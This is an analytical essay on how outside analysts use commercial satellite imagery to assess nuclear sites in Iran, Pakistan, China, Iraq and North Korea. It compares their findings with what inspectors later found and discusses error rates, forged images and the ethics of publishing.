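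Baxter, then a doctoral student, also saw no substation or high-voltage lines, no entrance for trucks and no bare patches in the snow where warm air from underground should have escaped. He found no motor vehicle on the grounds in more than a dozen images taken over ten years. The lack of vehicles proves little, because if trucks stood in the open for 2 per cent of daylight hours, there would be a 78 per cent chance that none appeared in 12 images. The passport factory presumably had deliveries too, and none of the images showed them.

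Comparison with Patton's 3-D models of known Iranian and North Korean plants suggested that the four narrow halls would have no room for the autoclaves and other equipment. The group's diagram was not to scale.

A centrifuge plant has no use for a lead door, because uranium gives off mostly alpha particles, which a couple of sheets of paper can stop. Analysts found the same photograph of the door on the website of an Iranian company that makes doors for bank vaults. Other photographs showed the door in the company's warehouse, which had windows.

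Finally, Lewis found a volunteer for OpenStreetMap, a free online map, who had driven to and from the site in 2014 and uploaded GPS tracks of his trips. The tracks showed him passing at speed through places where the group had reported roadblocks. He told Lewis by email that the factory made identity documents and that foreign contractors visited regularly. The US government said it did not believe the group, and the story soon dropped out of the news.

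This does not rule out a secret basement, which a visitor might not see, or the "research and development" that the group had also spoken of. That work might need only a few centrifuges in an ordinary room, which would leave almost none of the signatures that Baxter looked for. But the group had offered the underground halls and the door as its evidence, and neither held up when checked.

### Measuring Pakistan's second Khushab reactor

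In July 2006 the Institute for Science and International Security published images of a new reactor at Khushab, where Pakistan makes plutonium for weapons. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor*, Albright and Brannan (2006) identified a round metal object, about 5 metres across, as the reactor vessel. They estimated that a vessel that size could support more than 1,000 megawatts of heat, compared with about 50 for the existing reactor. A reactor that powerful would produce over 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 40 to 50 weapons. They said the estimate was uncertain, but the *Washington Post* reported the number of weapons on its front page.

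American officials rejected the analysis within days. Business Recorder's *US disputes report on new Khushab nuclear reactor* (2006) quoted a spokesman as saying, "We have consulted with our experts and believe the analysis is wrong." The officials published no evidence, and the administration was promoting a nuclear deal with India, so it may have welcomed a smaller figure. Independent analysts had doubts too. In Arms Control Wonk's *Pak Bomb Factory* (2006), Lewis praised the discovery but could not reproduce the calculation from the images.

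In *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor*, Albright and Brannan (2006) defended the institute's position. They argued that builders install a reactor vessel before its shielding, and that only one round metal object was visible. They also cited American reactors with vessels of roughly that size, which had started at about 300 megawatts and eventually exceeded 2,000.

The best public rebuttal was *What is the Size of Khushab II?* (2006), by the physicist Thomas Cochran. He agreed that the size of a reactor building is a poor guide to its power, but thought the ring was probably a radiation shield for a smaller vessel. In an Indian reactor of 40 megawatts, the vessel was 2.8 metres across and the iron shield around it about 5.4 metres. The vessels he examined had come from factories in one piece, and their walls were thinner than the ring in the image. Cochran put the new reactor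 at 40 to 100 megawatts, and predicted that its cooling towers would settle the matter once Pakistan built them.

By 2010 the towers were visible, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) noted that they resembled the first reactor's towers. Patton (2012), in *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, used the towers' area to estimate a power of 40 to 90 megawatts for each of the three reactors completed by then.

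Almost all of a plutonium reactor's power ends up as waste heat, so its cooling equipment limits how much power it can produce. Data centres also have to remove their heat. The table converts Cochran's measurements of the first reactor's cooling tower into an estimate of how many weapons the reactor's plutonium could supply. The allowances for measurement error and days of operation are illustrative.

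| Step | Assumption | Result | Highest divided by lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area of cooling tower | 58 × 10 m, each side within 0.7 m | 533–628 m² | 1.2 |
| Heat removed | 0.093–0.116 MW per m² | 50–73 MW | 1.5 |
| Reactor power | Patton's range | 40–90 MW | 2.3 |
| Plutonium a year | 0.9 g per megawatt-day, 150–300 days | 5–24 kg | 4.5 |
| Weapons a year | 2–5 kg of plutonium each | 1–12 | 11 |

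The figure of 0.9 grams follows from the institute's estimate that 1,000 megawatts over 220 days would yield 200 kilograms of plutonium. The institute assumed 4 to 5 kilograms per weapon, while Cochran thought Pakistan might need only 2 to 3 if it combined plutonium with enriched uranium. The extremes in the last row are unlikely because every assumption would have to err in the same direction. Even so, analysts who know the area to within 10 per cent can estimate the number of weapons only to within a factor of about ten.

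The institute had measured the ring roughly correctly but had probably misidentified it, so wider ranges would not have fixed the original estimate. The reactor existed and did make plutonium, so the claim about its function was wrong only about scale.

### Chinese tunnels and new buildings in Iraq

In 2011 a Georgetown University study led by Phillip Karber suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. The study started from the network of tunnels, reportedly 3,000 miles long, that China had dug for its missile forces. Karber asked why a country with only about 300 warheads would need so many tunnels. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) answered that a government fearing an American attack might dig on this scale to protect a small force.

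Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, instead checked whether China had enough fissile material for 3,000 warheads. An arsenal of that many modern warheads would need 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium. China had about 1.8 tonnes, enough for 450 to 600 warheads at most, and far too little enriched uranium. He estimated that China had about 240 warheads.

Lewis and his colleague Gregory Kulacki traced the high number to its source. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), Karber had cited Chinese blog posts, some of which repeated a 1995 internet discussion of a Hong Kong magazine article. Kulacki found the magazine in a Hong Kong library. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, he reports that its figures closely matched those in a 1986 article by an American, Bradley Hahn, so some of Karber's Chinese evidence was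 repeating an old American estimate.

The head of US Strategic Command also rejected the high numbers in 2012 and put the arsenal at "several hundred" (Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*). China has since expanded its arsenal, which a 2025 report put at about 600 warheads, still a fifth of Karber's figure (The Cipher Brief's *What is the Actual State of China's Nuclear Force?*). The tunnels were real, but Karber based his claim of thousands of warheads on a guess about what the tunnels were for.

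The Iraqi case had higher stakes because the United States was considering an invasion. In 2002 the research group GlobalSecurity.org published an image of new construction at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Inspectors had been out of the country since 1998. In September Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's inspection team for Iraq, said commercial images showed new and rebuilt buildings at several sites his team used to visit (Fox News' *U.N. Satellite Images Show Unexplained Construction in Iraq*). The agency stressed that nobody could conclude from the images that Iraq had restarted a weapons programme. The Irish Times' *Buildings on nuclear sites cause concern* reported that the White House nevertheless expressed concern.

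Iraq held up the Tuwaitha image at a press conference, denied any military purpose and took journalists on a guided tour, though a controlled tour proved little about the buildings. *Spy Photos That Made History*, by Brown, who worked for GlobalSecurity.org, calls the episode the first time that a private group had used commercial images to influence a country suspected of seeking such weapons. Inspectors returned that November. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of renewed nuclear work in the buildings that satellite images had shown to be new or rebuilt. The analysts were right that the buildings existed but wrong about their suspected function.

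### Forged images

The images in these cases were genuine, but images can also be falsified. In July 2014, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, the Russian defence ministry displayed satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers within range on the day of the crash. Bellingcat later determined that the images were older and had been altered, according to Puccioni and Ashdown's *Growth of commercial satellite imagery analysis raises ethical challenges*.

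AI image generators have made this kind of deception easier. An analyst can ask where a picture came from and look for it in the satellite company's archive. The analyst can also work out the sun's height from the date and time and check whether the shadows are the right length. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a building 20 metres tall should cast a shadow of about 35 metres on level ground. But a careful forger can get the shadows right, and better generators will leave fewer visible flaws.

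A forged satellite image is harder to pass off when analysts can compare it with one from an unrelated company. If a forger adds an enrichment hall that doesn't exist, anyone can order a new image and find an empty field. A fake truck or missile launcher is harder to disprove, because a real one could have driven away before the next satellite passed. Convincing fakes also make it easier for governments to dismiss genuine images.

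### An unknown error rate and the ethics of publishing

Nobody appears to have measured how often open-source findings are wrong, or whether findings labelled "probable" are right more often than those labelled "possible". Someone would have to collect a large sample of findings, including forgotten ones, and learn the truth about each. Inspectors can settle some cases, but not at places they cannot enter, such as Kangson, a disputed site in North Korea. Missed facilities are even harder to count. Outside analysts identified the reactor at Al Kibar only after Israel bombed it in 2007. The well-known errors are a poor guide to the overall rate because they come from cases that attracted enough attention for someone to check.

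Access to secret images does not prevent such mistakes. In 1998 some American intelligence analysts suspected that a large tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, was meant to house a hidden reactor and a plutonium extraction plant. American inspectors later visited the site and found that it was not suitable for either.

Government analysts have more training and stricter review than outside analysts. Puccioni and Ashdown write that intelligence services generally require a second person to check an analysis before it goes out, while outside groups have few qualified reviewers and sometimes compete with one another. Secrecy agreements may prevent former officials from correcting public errors they spot.

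A correct finding can also do harm. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, an analyst at the defence publisher Jane's concluded from satellite images that all the reactors were damaged, although the Japanese government had acknowledged damage to only two. Jane's had to weigh the public's need to know against the risk of panic during an evacuation. Published reports also told the public that North Korea's plutonium reactor was running, citing warm water flowing from a pipe there. The North Koreans then tried to hide the pipe in 2013, which made later monitoring somewhat harder. A government may also want its activity to be seen. North Korea launched a rocket in April 2009 during the few minutes when a commercial satellite was overhead, perhaps deliberately.

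Checking a claim can expose private people as well. To confirm that his witness in the Matiran case was real, Lewis worked out the man's employer, address, hobbies and marital status. He published almost none of it, but no rule required him to hold it back.

At a workshop in Colorado in July 2019, analysts, satellite companies and journalists discussed a professional association, university courses and formal accreditation. Accreditation would help editors judge whom to trust, but it could make it harder for newcomers to be heard. Patton and Baxter were students when they helped correct other people's mistakes. Requiring analysts to publish the measurements and assumptions behind each estimate would exclude fewer people, and would have let Lewis check the Khushab figure in 2006.

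## Public findings about Iran, where inspectors could check them

IAEA inspectors visited many of Iran's nuclear sites between 2003 and 2025, so we can often compare what outside analysts thought about a building with what inspectors found in it. The analysts were usually right about what Iran had built and where. They were less reliable about what it was for, unless Iran or the inspectors supplied information that the images could not.

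### The disclosure of Natanz

American intelligence agencies probably suspected an enrichment plant near Natanz, in central Iran, well before the public heard of it. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) quotes a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs, who wrote that their suspicions had been growing stronger for about a year. The agencies had secret satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. They also suspected a plant near the town of Arak of making heavy water, which is needed by some reactors suited to producing plutonium. Around mid-2002, according to Hibbs, the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates of both sites, and a few IAEA staff began studying commercial satellite images of them.

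The public learned of the sites on 14 August 2002 from a Washington press conference held by the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exiled opposition group that later made the claim about the passport factory at Matiran. The group was right that Iran was building nuclear facilities at both sites, but Al Bawaba's *U.S. says Iran has secret program to develop nuclear weapons, Tehran denies* (2002) reports that it described Natanz as a fuel production plant and research laboratory. A fuel plant makes uranium into reactor fuel but does not enrich it, so it is much less useful to a weapons programme. Jeffrey Lewis thinks someone leaked the American findings to the group, which then got the details wrong. The timing fits, but he offered no direct evidence of a leak.

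The Institute for Science and International Security used the group's rough directions to search a satellite company's archive and found an image of Natanz from 16 September. CNN showed the pictures on 12 December. In its report, the institute judged that a fuel plant was unlikely and that the site "possibly" had an enrichment plant. It thought centrifuges were the most likely enrichment method, given the type of buildings. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, credits the institute's Corey Hinderstein with being the first to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant.

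The institute cited "confidential sources" as well as the picture, so one of the most famous findings in open-source intelligence was only partly open-source. The picture showed huge underground halls with very thick walls, which suggested Iran feared an air attack, but a state might want to protect many kinds of military or nuclear plant this way. Defense One credits outside analysts with identifying the function of Natanz, but leaves out that the US government had already done so in secret, and that the institute's unnamed sources may have known this.

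Governments disagreed about what the images showed, though neither Iran nor Russia denied that the buildings existed. CNN (2002) reported that senior American officials were convinced Iran was building large plants that could produce material for weapons. An Iranian government spokesman said, "We don't have any hidden atomic activities," and added that the IAEA could visit (CACI Analyst, 2002). Russia's atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, had a commercial reason to play down the news, because Russia was building a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr. According to Islamweb's *Russia Says No Violations in Iranian Nuclear Plans*, he said, "You cannot assume anything from the published photographs."

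Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had already planned to visit Iran that December. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran asked him to postpone the trip just before the institute published. On 9 February 2003 President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the enrichment plant in a televised speech. ElBaradei reached Natanz on 21 February, about ten weeks after the CNN broadcast. Agency officials saw about 160 centrifuges running without uranium in a pilot plant, and parts for another 1,000, which confirmed that Natanz was an enrichment plant.

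The images probably didn't cause this visit, since ElBaradei had arranged it before they came out. Iran had also told the agency in September that it was building new fuel-cycle facilities, though the Arms Control Association found it unclear when the IAEA first decided to visit the sites. But the images publicly corrected the exile group's description and let American officials talk about Natanz without showing a secret picture.

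Once inspectors had established that Natanz held centrifuges, analysts could use the images to estimate how many it might hold. In *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, Albright and Hinderstein (2003) measured two main underground halls of about 190 by 170 metres each. Allowing roughly one square metre per machine, they estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000 centrifuges. If each machine did up to 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, the plant could do up to 250,000 a year. The images supplied only the size of the halls, so both estimates also depended on assumptions about the machines and how closely Iran would pack them.

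Even a perfect estimate would not have revealed Iran's intentions. Iran said it planned power reactors totalling 6,000 megawatts, which would need about 600,000 units a year. Natanz could have supplied about 40 per cent of that, and Albright and Hinderstein accepted that its size supported Iran's civilian explanation. But they also calculated that 10,000 units a year, 4 per cent of the plant's capacity, could produce enough highly enriched uranium for three weapons annually.

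The discovery also did not prove that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Under the rules that Iran then accepted, it did not have to let inspectors into a new facility until six months before it brought in nuclear material. Many other governments had agreed to give notice before construction began, but Iran had refused. The clearest early evidence of a breach came in June 2003, when the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare uranium it had imported in 1991, a failure that no satellite image could have revealed.

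### The fire of July 2020

Analysts identified another building at Natanz much faster in 2020, with no help from inspectors. On 2 July Iran's atomic energy organisation announced an incident at what it called an industrial shed under construction, and released a photograph of a scorched building. Within hours, outside analysts matched the photograph to satellite images and said the building was a centrifuge assembly workshop. A few days later the organisation's spokesman conceded that the damage was significant and could slow production of advanced centrifuges, and in August he blamed sabotage.

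This was an easier problem than Natanz in 2002. Iran had opened the workshop publicly in 2018, so analysts only had to show that the burnt building was the same one, rather than infer what an unfamiliar building was used for. Iran also had little reason to stick to its first account, because it wanted to announce a replacement workshop. Satellite images could not show who had caused the explosion.

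In September 2020 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced a new underground facility. According to Planet, which sells the satellite images, Jeffrey Lewis and other analysts then raced to find it. They found new digging in the mountains beside Natanz, at a place now usually called Pickaxe Mountain.

### Parchin and Taleghan 2

Parchin is a large military complex south-east of Tehran where Iran makes warheads and missile engines. A dispute over whether Iran also tested explosives for a nuclear weapon there has lasted more than 20 years. Inspectors visited some of the buildings in 2005 and found nothing unusual. In 2011 the IAEA reported information from member states that, around 2000, Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosives tests in a building the inspectors had not seen. In early 2012, the agency asked to visit that building.

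Iran refused for more than three years. Meanwhile, commercial images showed crews demolishing small structures, removing soil and laying asphalt around the building. Many analysts reasonably inferred that Iran was destroying evidence, but nobody could tell from the images what the evidence might have been.

In September 2015 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, finally went inside the building and saw signs of recent renovation but no equipment. Iranian technicians took samples for the agency. That December the IAEA said its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. The IAEA also said that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to check what the building had been used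 for.

In 2018, Israel seized a large archive of documents on Iran's past weapons programme, including photographs of an explosives chamber at Parchin. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive* discusses the archive's lessons about inspections. Iran called the documents forgeries. They make the suspicions about Parchin considerably more likely to be true, but because they came from an Israeli spying operation, governments friendly to Iran can dismiss them more easily than a finding by inspectors.

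The argument is now about another building in the complex, Taleghan 2. Israeli officials say Iran used it to develop advanced explosives and conduct experiments for its weapons programme in the early 2000s. Israel bombed it in October 2024 and again in March 2026. CNN and the Institute for Science and International Security analysed images of repairs to the building, which CNN published in July 2026. Crissy (2026), in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site*, reports that images from early June showed crews clearing debris and putting temporary covers over three bomb holes. Later images showed them sealing the holes more permanently.

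Crissy writes that these repairs "could constitute a breach" of the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed on 17 June 2026 to stop their war. In it, Iran promised not to advance its nuclear programme during 60 days of talks. The early June images cannot show a breach, because the crews did that work before the signing. Pavithran's *Is Iran rebuilding its nuclear sites?* dates later images to between 22 June and 7 July, which makes them more relevant. But the repairs would be a breach only if Taleghan 2 is part of the current nuclear programme and repairing a bombed roof counts as advancing that programme. The first condition depends on the building's function, and the two sides have disputed function at Parchin since the 2000s. The second depends on what the memorandum means. Lawfare describes its commitment as maintaining the "status quo", which could require Iran to leave a damaged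 building damaged, or could allow it to restore what it already had.

### When the inspectors lost access

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Outside analysts quickly published images of the damage. Fillmore, writing for the Middlebury Institute, notes that the conclusions of Lewis's team contradicted some of the Trump administration's statements. Lewis thought the strikes on the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, near Qom, had succeeded, but he disputed the official claim that this had ended Iran's programme. Iran still had its enriched uranium, and nobody had tried to hit the underground complex beside Natanz, where Iran could make more centrifuges.

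Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In November 2025 the agency's board passed a resolution asking for information about the uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how safeguards might resume at those sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

The most serious loss was the record of where the uranium was. Before the strikes, inspectors had measured Iran's stockpile and tracked it with seals, cameras and repeat visits. The agency calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. Al-Monitor (2026) puts the highly enriched stock at about 970 pounds, or 440 kilograms, which could supply as many as ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Much of it is thought to lie deep beneath the nuclear complex at Isfahan, but the agency cannot confirm this.

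Satellites are badly suited to looking for this uranium. Iran kept it as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature. The whole stock would have a volume of about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds. Iran has to divide it among many small cylinders to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but a few trucks could still carry them all. An analyst might see trucks at a tunnel entrance and be unable to tell whether they were carrying uranium.

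Satellites can still show whether Iran is rebuilding a large plant. In June 2026, a year after the strikes, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington group that favours strong pressure on Iran, said there was no public evidence of renewed enrichment at the plants Iran had previously declared. That finding is useful, especially from a group with no wish to reassure anyone about Iran, but it does not cover undeclared plants, and a small one could fit in an ordinary industrial building. The IAEA reported the same month that it could not verify the status of the bombed plants or the nuclear material linked to them.

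### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran has said since 2021 that Pickaxe Mountain is a centrifuge factory, according to FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). Western intelligence agencies suspect that Iran is also building an enrichment plant there, and both accounts could be true. Lewis wrote in 2025 that Iran had moved a centrifuge production line into the mountain in 2022. His team estimated that the complex had at least 10,000 square metres of floor space, and he said outsiders did not really know what else it might contain.

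A comparison with the Natanz halls suggests why the agencies are worried. At Albright and Hinderstein's rough figure of one square metre per machine, even a third of that floor would have room for more than 3,000 centrifuges. This calculation covers only space, which a factory would also need. The floor area is itself uncertain because the halls are under rock.

In September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that satellite images were not enough to determine what was happening at the mountain, and called for IAEA inspectors to check. CSIS noted that his government was barring those inspectors. But he was right about the images, since CSIS offered at least three explanations for the construction. The first was that Iran was finishing the centrifuge assembly plant it had announced.

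The dispute became more dangerous in 2026. Iran was still building at the mountain after signing the June memorandum, and FDD called this a violation. On 21 July President Trump said, "We'll be hitting that area pretty soon, and very heavily." He apparently did not carry out the threat. Ynet's *Construction at Iran's 'Mountain of Mashing' Surges Over the Year* notes that the site had escaped damage in both wars.

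In September CSIS published a longer study of the site, Bermudez's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). It used six years of images from several sources, the latest from 9 August, which helped put the new construction in context despite that year's restrictions on Middle East images. CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) reports that the analysts found more road activity in 2026 than at any earlier time. Iran had raised and hardened the tunnel entrances, paved the internal roads, and flattened or removed the excavated rock.

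Israeli intelligence had reportedly concluded that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. The CSIS analysts said they could neither support nor refute this. Hardened entrances would suit an enrichment plant, but also a centrifuge factory that Iran expects to be attacked, and Trump had publicly threatened to bomb the site. The paved roads suggest that Iran expects to use the site soon, or at least regularly. None of this is strong evidence for one purpose over the other.

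In 2003, inspectors entered Natanz about ten weeks after the public first saw satellite images of it. The IAEA has asked Iran for information about Pickaxe Mountain and for access to it, and Iran has reportedly never answered. Analysts have watched the construction there for six years and can describe it in great detail, but the question that matters most to other governments remains unanswered.

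### A site with no known purpose

In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security published images of another underground complex, at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) reports that the institute saw the first land clearing in December 2025 and excavation by April, and that the work had spread to other parts of the site by June. Iran may also be building a fence around about 12,000 acres (49 square kilometres).

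The institute said the location, the apparent security and the speed of the work raised the possibility of a military use, such as missiles or other weapons. It also said the images did not establish the site's purpose or any link to the nuclear programme. This caution is sensible because Iran puts both missile bases and nuclear facilities under mountains, so a new tunnel does not point to enrichment in particular. The location is also weak evidence, since any site in that part of the country will be fairly close to a nuclear site.

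Discovering the site early may help inspectors if they ever visit Behjatabad. They will have pictures of it from before the tunnels existed, so they can check Iran's account of when it built each part. They can also use the images to ask specific questions about the excavation and the fence.

### Negotiations over access

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, it seemed that inspectors might return to the bombed sites. According to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the June memorandum called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions on Iranian oil. Inspectors would presumably have had to find and measure the uranium before anyone could confirm that Iran had diluted it. But the two sides disagreed almost immediately about access. Iran indicated that key sites would stay closed until it had a final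 deal and relief from sanctions. Reuters (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, who now leads the IAEA, said on 26 June that the memorandum did give his inspectors access.

The fighting resumed before they could settle the matter. The agreement collapsed less than a month after the signing, according to Associated Press' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026). Pearls and Irritations' *Why the US-Iran ceasefire collapsed* reports that the agreement's 60 days ran out in mid-August with the talks deadlocked.

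Inspectors have done very little in Iran since. In September Grossi said they had gone six months with virtually no access to its nuclear facilities. On 19 November he told the board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

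Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to state-run Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He has a point about how the disruption began, since Israel and the United States bombed sites under safeguards. Iran may also fear that what inspectors learn will help its enemies choose targets. But its safeguards agreement still requires it to account for its nuclear material, and the longer it refuses, the harder it will be to establish what happened to the uranium.

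Qatar is trying to broker an interim agreement between the United States and Iran. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported on 5 December that under a Qatari draft the United States would lift its naval blockade and release some frozen Iranian assets in exchange for Iran admitting IAEA inspectors to the bombed sites. Talks on the nuclear programme would follow. Iran was considering the draft, and the White House had not responded. The draft relies on a separate arrangement between Iran and Oman for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States objects to that arrangement. In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that negotiations with the United States had not begun and that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad, Xinhua reported.

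Access to the bombed sites would let inspectors look for the missing uranium, but the draft as reported does not mention Pickaxe Mountain, which nobody has bombed. Unless negotiators add it, inspectors could return to Natanz but have no right under the interim deal to enter the nearby mountain.

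## Public findings about North Korea, where inspectors could not go

IAEA inspectors left North Korea in April 2009 and have not returned. Since then, nobody has been able to enter a North Korean plant to check outside analysts' claims about it. The closest substitute is the photographs the North Korean government sometimes publishes of its leader, Kim Jong Un, touring a plant that analysts have argued about for years.

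### Watching Yongbyon from above

Most of North Korea's known nuclear work takes place at Yongbyon, a large complex north of Pyongyang. Inspectors worked there continuously from 1994 to 2002 and again from 2007 to 2009. North Korea had told them what most of the older buildings were for, so analysts mostly ask whether a building is in use and how much it produces.

Plutonium is the easier material to follow because the small reactor that makes it releases cooling water while it runs. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) reports that in the year to August 2024 the reactor stopped eleven times for a few days and once for up to 26 days. It then stopped for two months. In November 2024, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the two-month stop was long enough to load new fuel.

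Flowing water does not show the reactor's power level. At full power, the reactor produces about 25 megawatts of heat. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the figure used in the Khushab estimates, 250 days at full power would yield about 5.6 kilograms, enough for one or two weapons. Running at half power would yield half as much, but the outflow might look the same in an ordinary satellite image.

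Cold weather can help show whether a reactor is running. A newer and larger reactor at Yongbyon began discharging a strong flow of water in October 2023, but this might have been only a test of its pumps. In mid-December the IAEA saw steam above the outflow and melting ice in the river, which showed that the water was warm, and concluded that the reactor had started.

The plutonium stays in the used fuel until a chemical plant separates it, a step called reprocessing. The plant needs steam from a neighbouring building, so analysts watch that building for signs of operation. The steam building ran on and off for about two months in the summer of 2023, but the agency thought this was consistent with waste treatment or maintenance. Reprocessing a full load of fuel takes longer, so the length of a run is better evidence of reprocessing than the presence of steam.

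Vehicles usually show only that people are using a building, but they are more informative when their cargo is visible. The agency saw tanks and vessels arrive at a group of new buildings in Yongbyon's fuel plant, which fits its view that two of the buildings are for chemical processing.

Enriched uranium is much harder to track. A centrifuge plant gives off far less heat than a reactor, and North Korea put its first known plant inside an old fuel factory. The public learned of it only because North Korean officials showed it to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, on 12 November 2010. Albright and Brannan (2011) write in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program* that it had about 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker had expected a few dozen. North Korea had built the plant in about 18 months, at the most closely watched nuclear site in the country.

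Since then, analysts have tracked the plant mainly through its extensions. North Korea doubled the floor space in 2013 and added an annex in 2021 and 2022. The floor area limits how many centrifuges the plant can hold, but satellite images of the roof don't show how many are running or how far they enrich the uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Recent Doubling of Floor Space at North Korean Gas Centrifuge Plant* still left open whether North Korea had made any weapon-grade uranium.

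### The argument over Kangson

The best test of these methods is a building near Pyongyang that analysts argued about for six years. A defector had told South Korea that there was a secret enrichment plant in the area. According to *Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright, 2018), the man had worked near the plant but did not say he had worked in it, and South Korea passed his account to allied governments without judging whether it was true. In May 2018, *On the Question of Another North Korean Centrifuge Plant* (Albright, 2018) made the suspicion public, although Albright did not know where the building was.

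News reports then revealed that American intelligence called the site Kangson. Jeffrey Lewis's team at the Middlebury Institute searched around Chollima, a steel town called Kangson under Japanese rule. They compared its large buildings with propaganda footage of leaders visiting factories, and found one building that never appeared in the footage.

The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) reported the discovery that July. The main hall measured about 110 by 50 metres and stood inside a wall one kilometre long. In eight winter images, its roof was clear of snow while the roofs around it were covered. The site also had a monument of the kind that often commemorates a leader's visit. Many military factories could have a warm roof and a monument, so the claim depended heavily on an unnamed American official, who said this was the site that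 intelligence agencies suspected. The article called it an enrichment plant without qualification. Lewis was more careful, and told the magazine that "we can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant".

Within weeks, 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that the location in particular suggested a purpose other than enrichment. The IAEA said only that the building's size and surroundings were "not inconsistent" with enrichment, which Albright considered a weak endorsement.

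Albright had his own doubts about the building. It had two rows of windows, so it probably had at least two floors, unlike the Pakistani plants that North Korea had copied. He could not find the cooling units that keep centrifuge halls at a steady temperature in summer, though they were easy to see at Yongbyon. Trucks also came and went far more often than an enrichment plant should need. But governments had detected North Korean purchases in 2002 and 2003, while the building was going up, that would supply 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. Those purchases are good evidence that a second plant existed somewhere, but much weaker evidence that it was this building.

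38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (December 2020) made the fullest case against the claim that Kangson enriched uranium. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads that weigh several hundred kilograms each, too heavy for an upper floor. The site also seemed to lack workshops for maintaining centrifuges and equipment for handling uranium gas. A plant of that size should receive or send out 40 to 60 large gas cylinders a year, but governments watching the site had told a UN panel that they had seen none. 38 North concluded that Kangson probably made parts for centrifuges.

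In early 2024, North Korea began adding an annex to the main building. Images from 1 March showed walls for ten rooms, each about 11 by 9 metres. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (2024) judged that the rooms were too small for a centrifuge hall and were probably for storage or offices. By 27 March, tarpaulins covered the whole annex.

### The photographs of September 2024

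On 13 September 2024 North Korean state media published five photographs of Kim walking among centrifuges. They were the first pictures of the country's centrifuges that the public had seen. The captions did not say where he was.

Analysts began by counting the centrifuges. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) reports about 70 in each row, four rows in each section and six sections in the main hall, or about 1,680 machines. Another room held several hundred more, some not yet connected.

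Analysts relied mainly on the second room to identify the location. In NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024), Sam Lair said the outlines of its outer walls "line up well" with the new construction at Kangson. In The Hindu's *Photos likely show undeclared North Korea uranium enrichment site, analysts say* (2024), Lewis pointed to the annex's odd shape and its unusual columns and beams. Satellites had photographed the annex before it had a roof, so analysts could compare its floor plan with a picture taken inside. 38 North was less sure and thought the larger hall might be at Yongbyon.

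In November Grossi said the photographs were consistent with Kangson's main building and its new annex, and called the site an undeclared enrichment facility. In January 2025 North Korea published pictures from another visit, which Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, attribute to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025) also assigns the two sets of photographs to Kangson and Yongbyon. (VERTIC is a London research group that specialises in checking compliance with treaties.)

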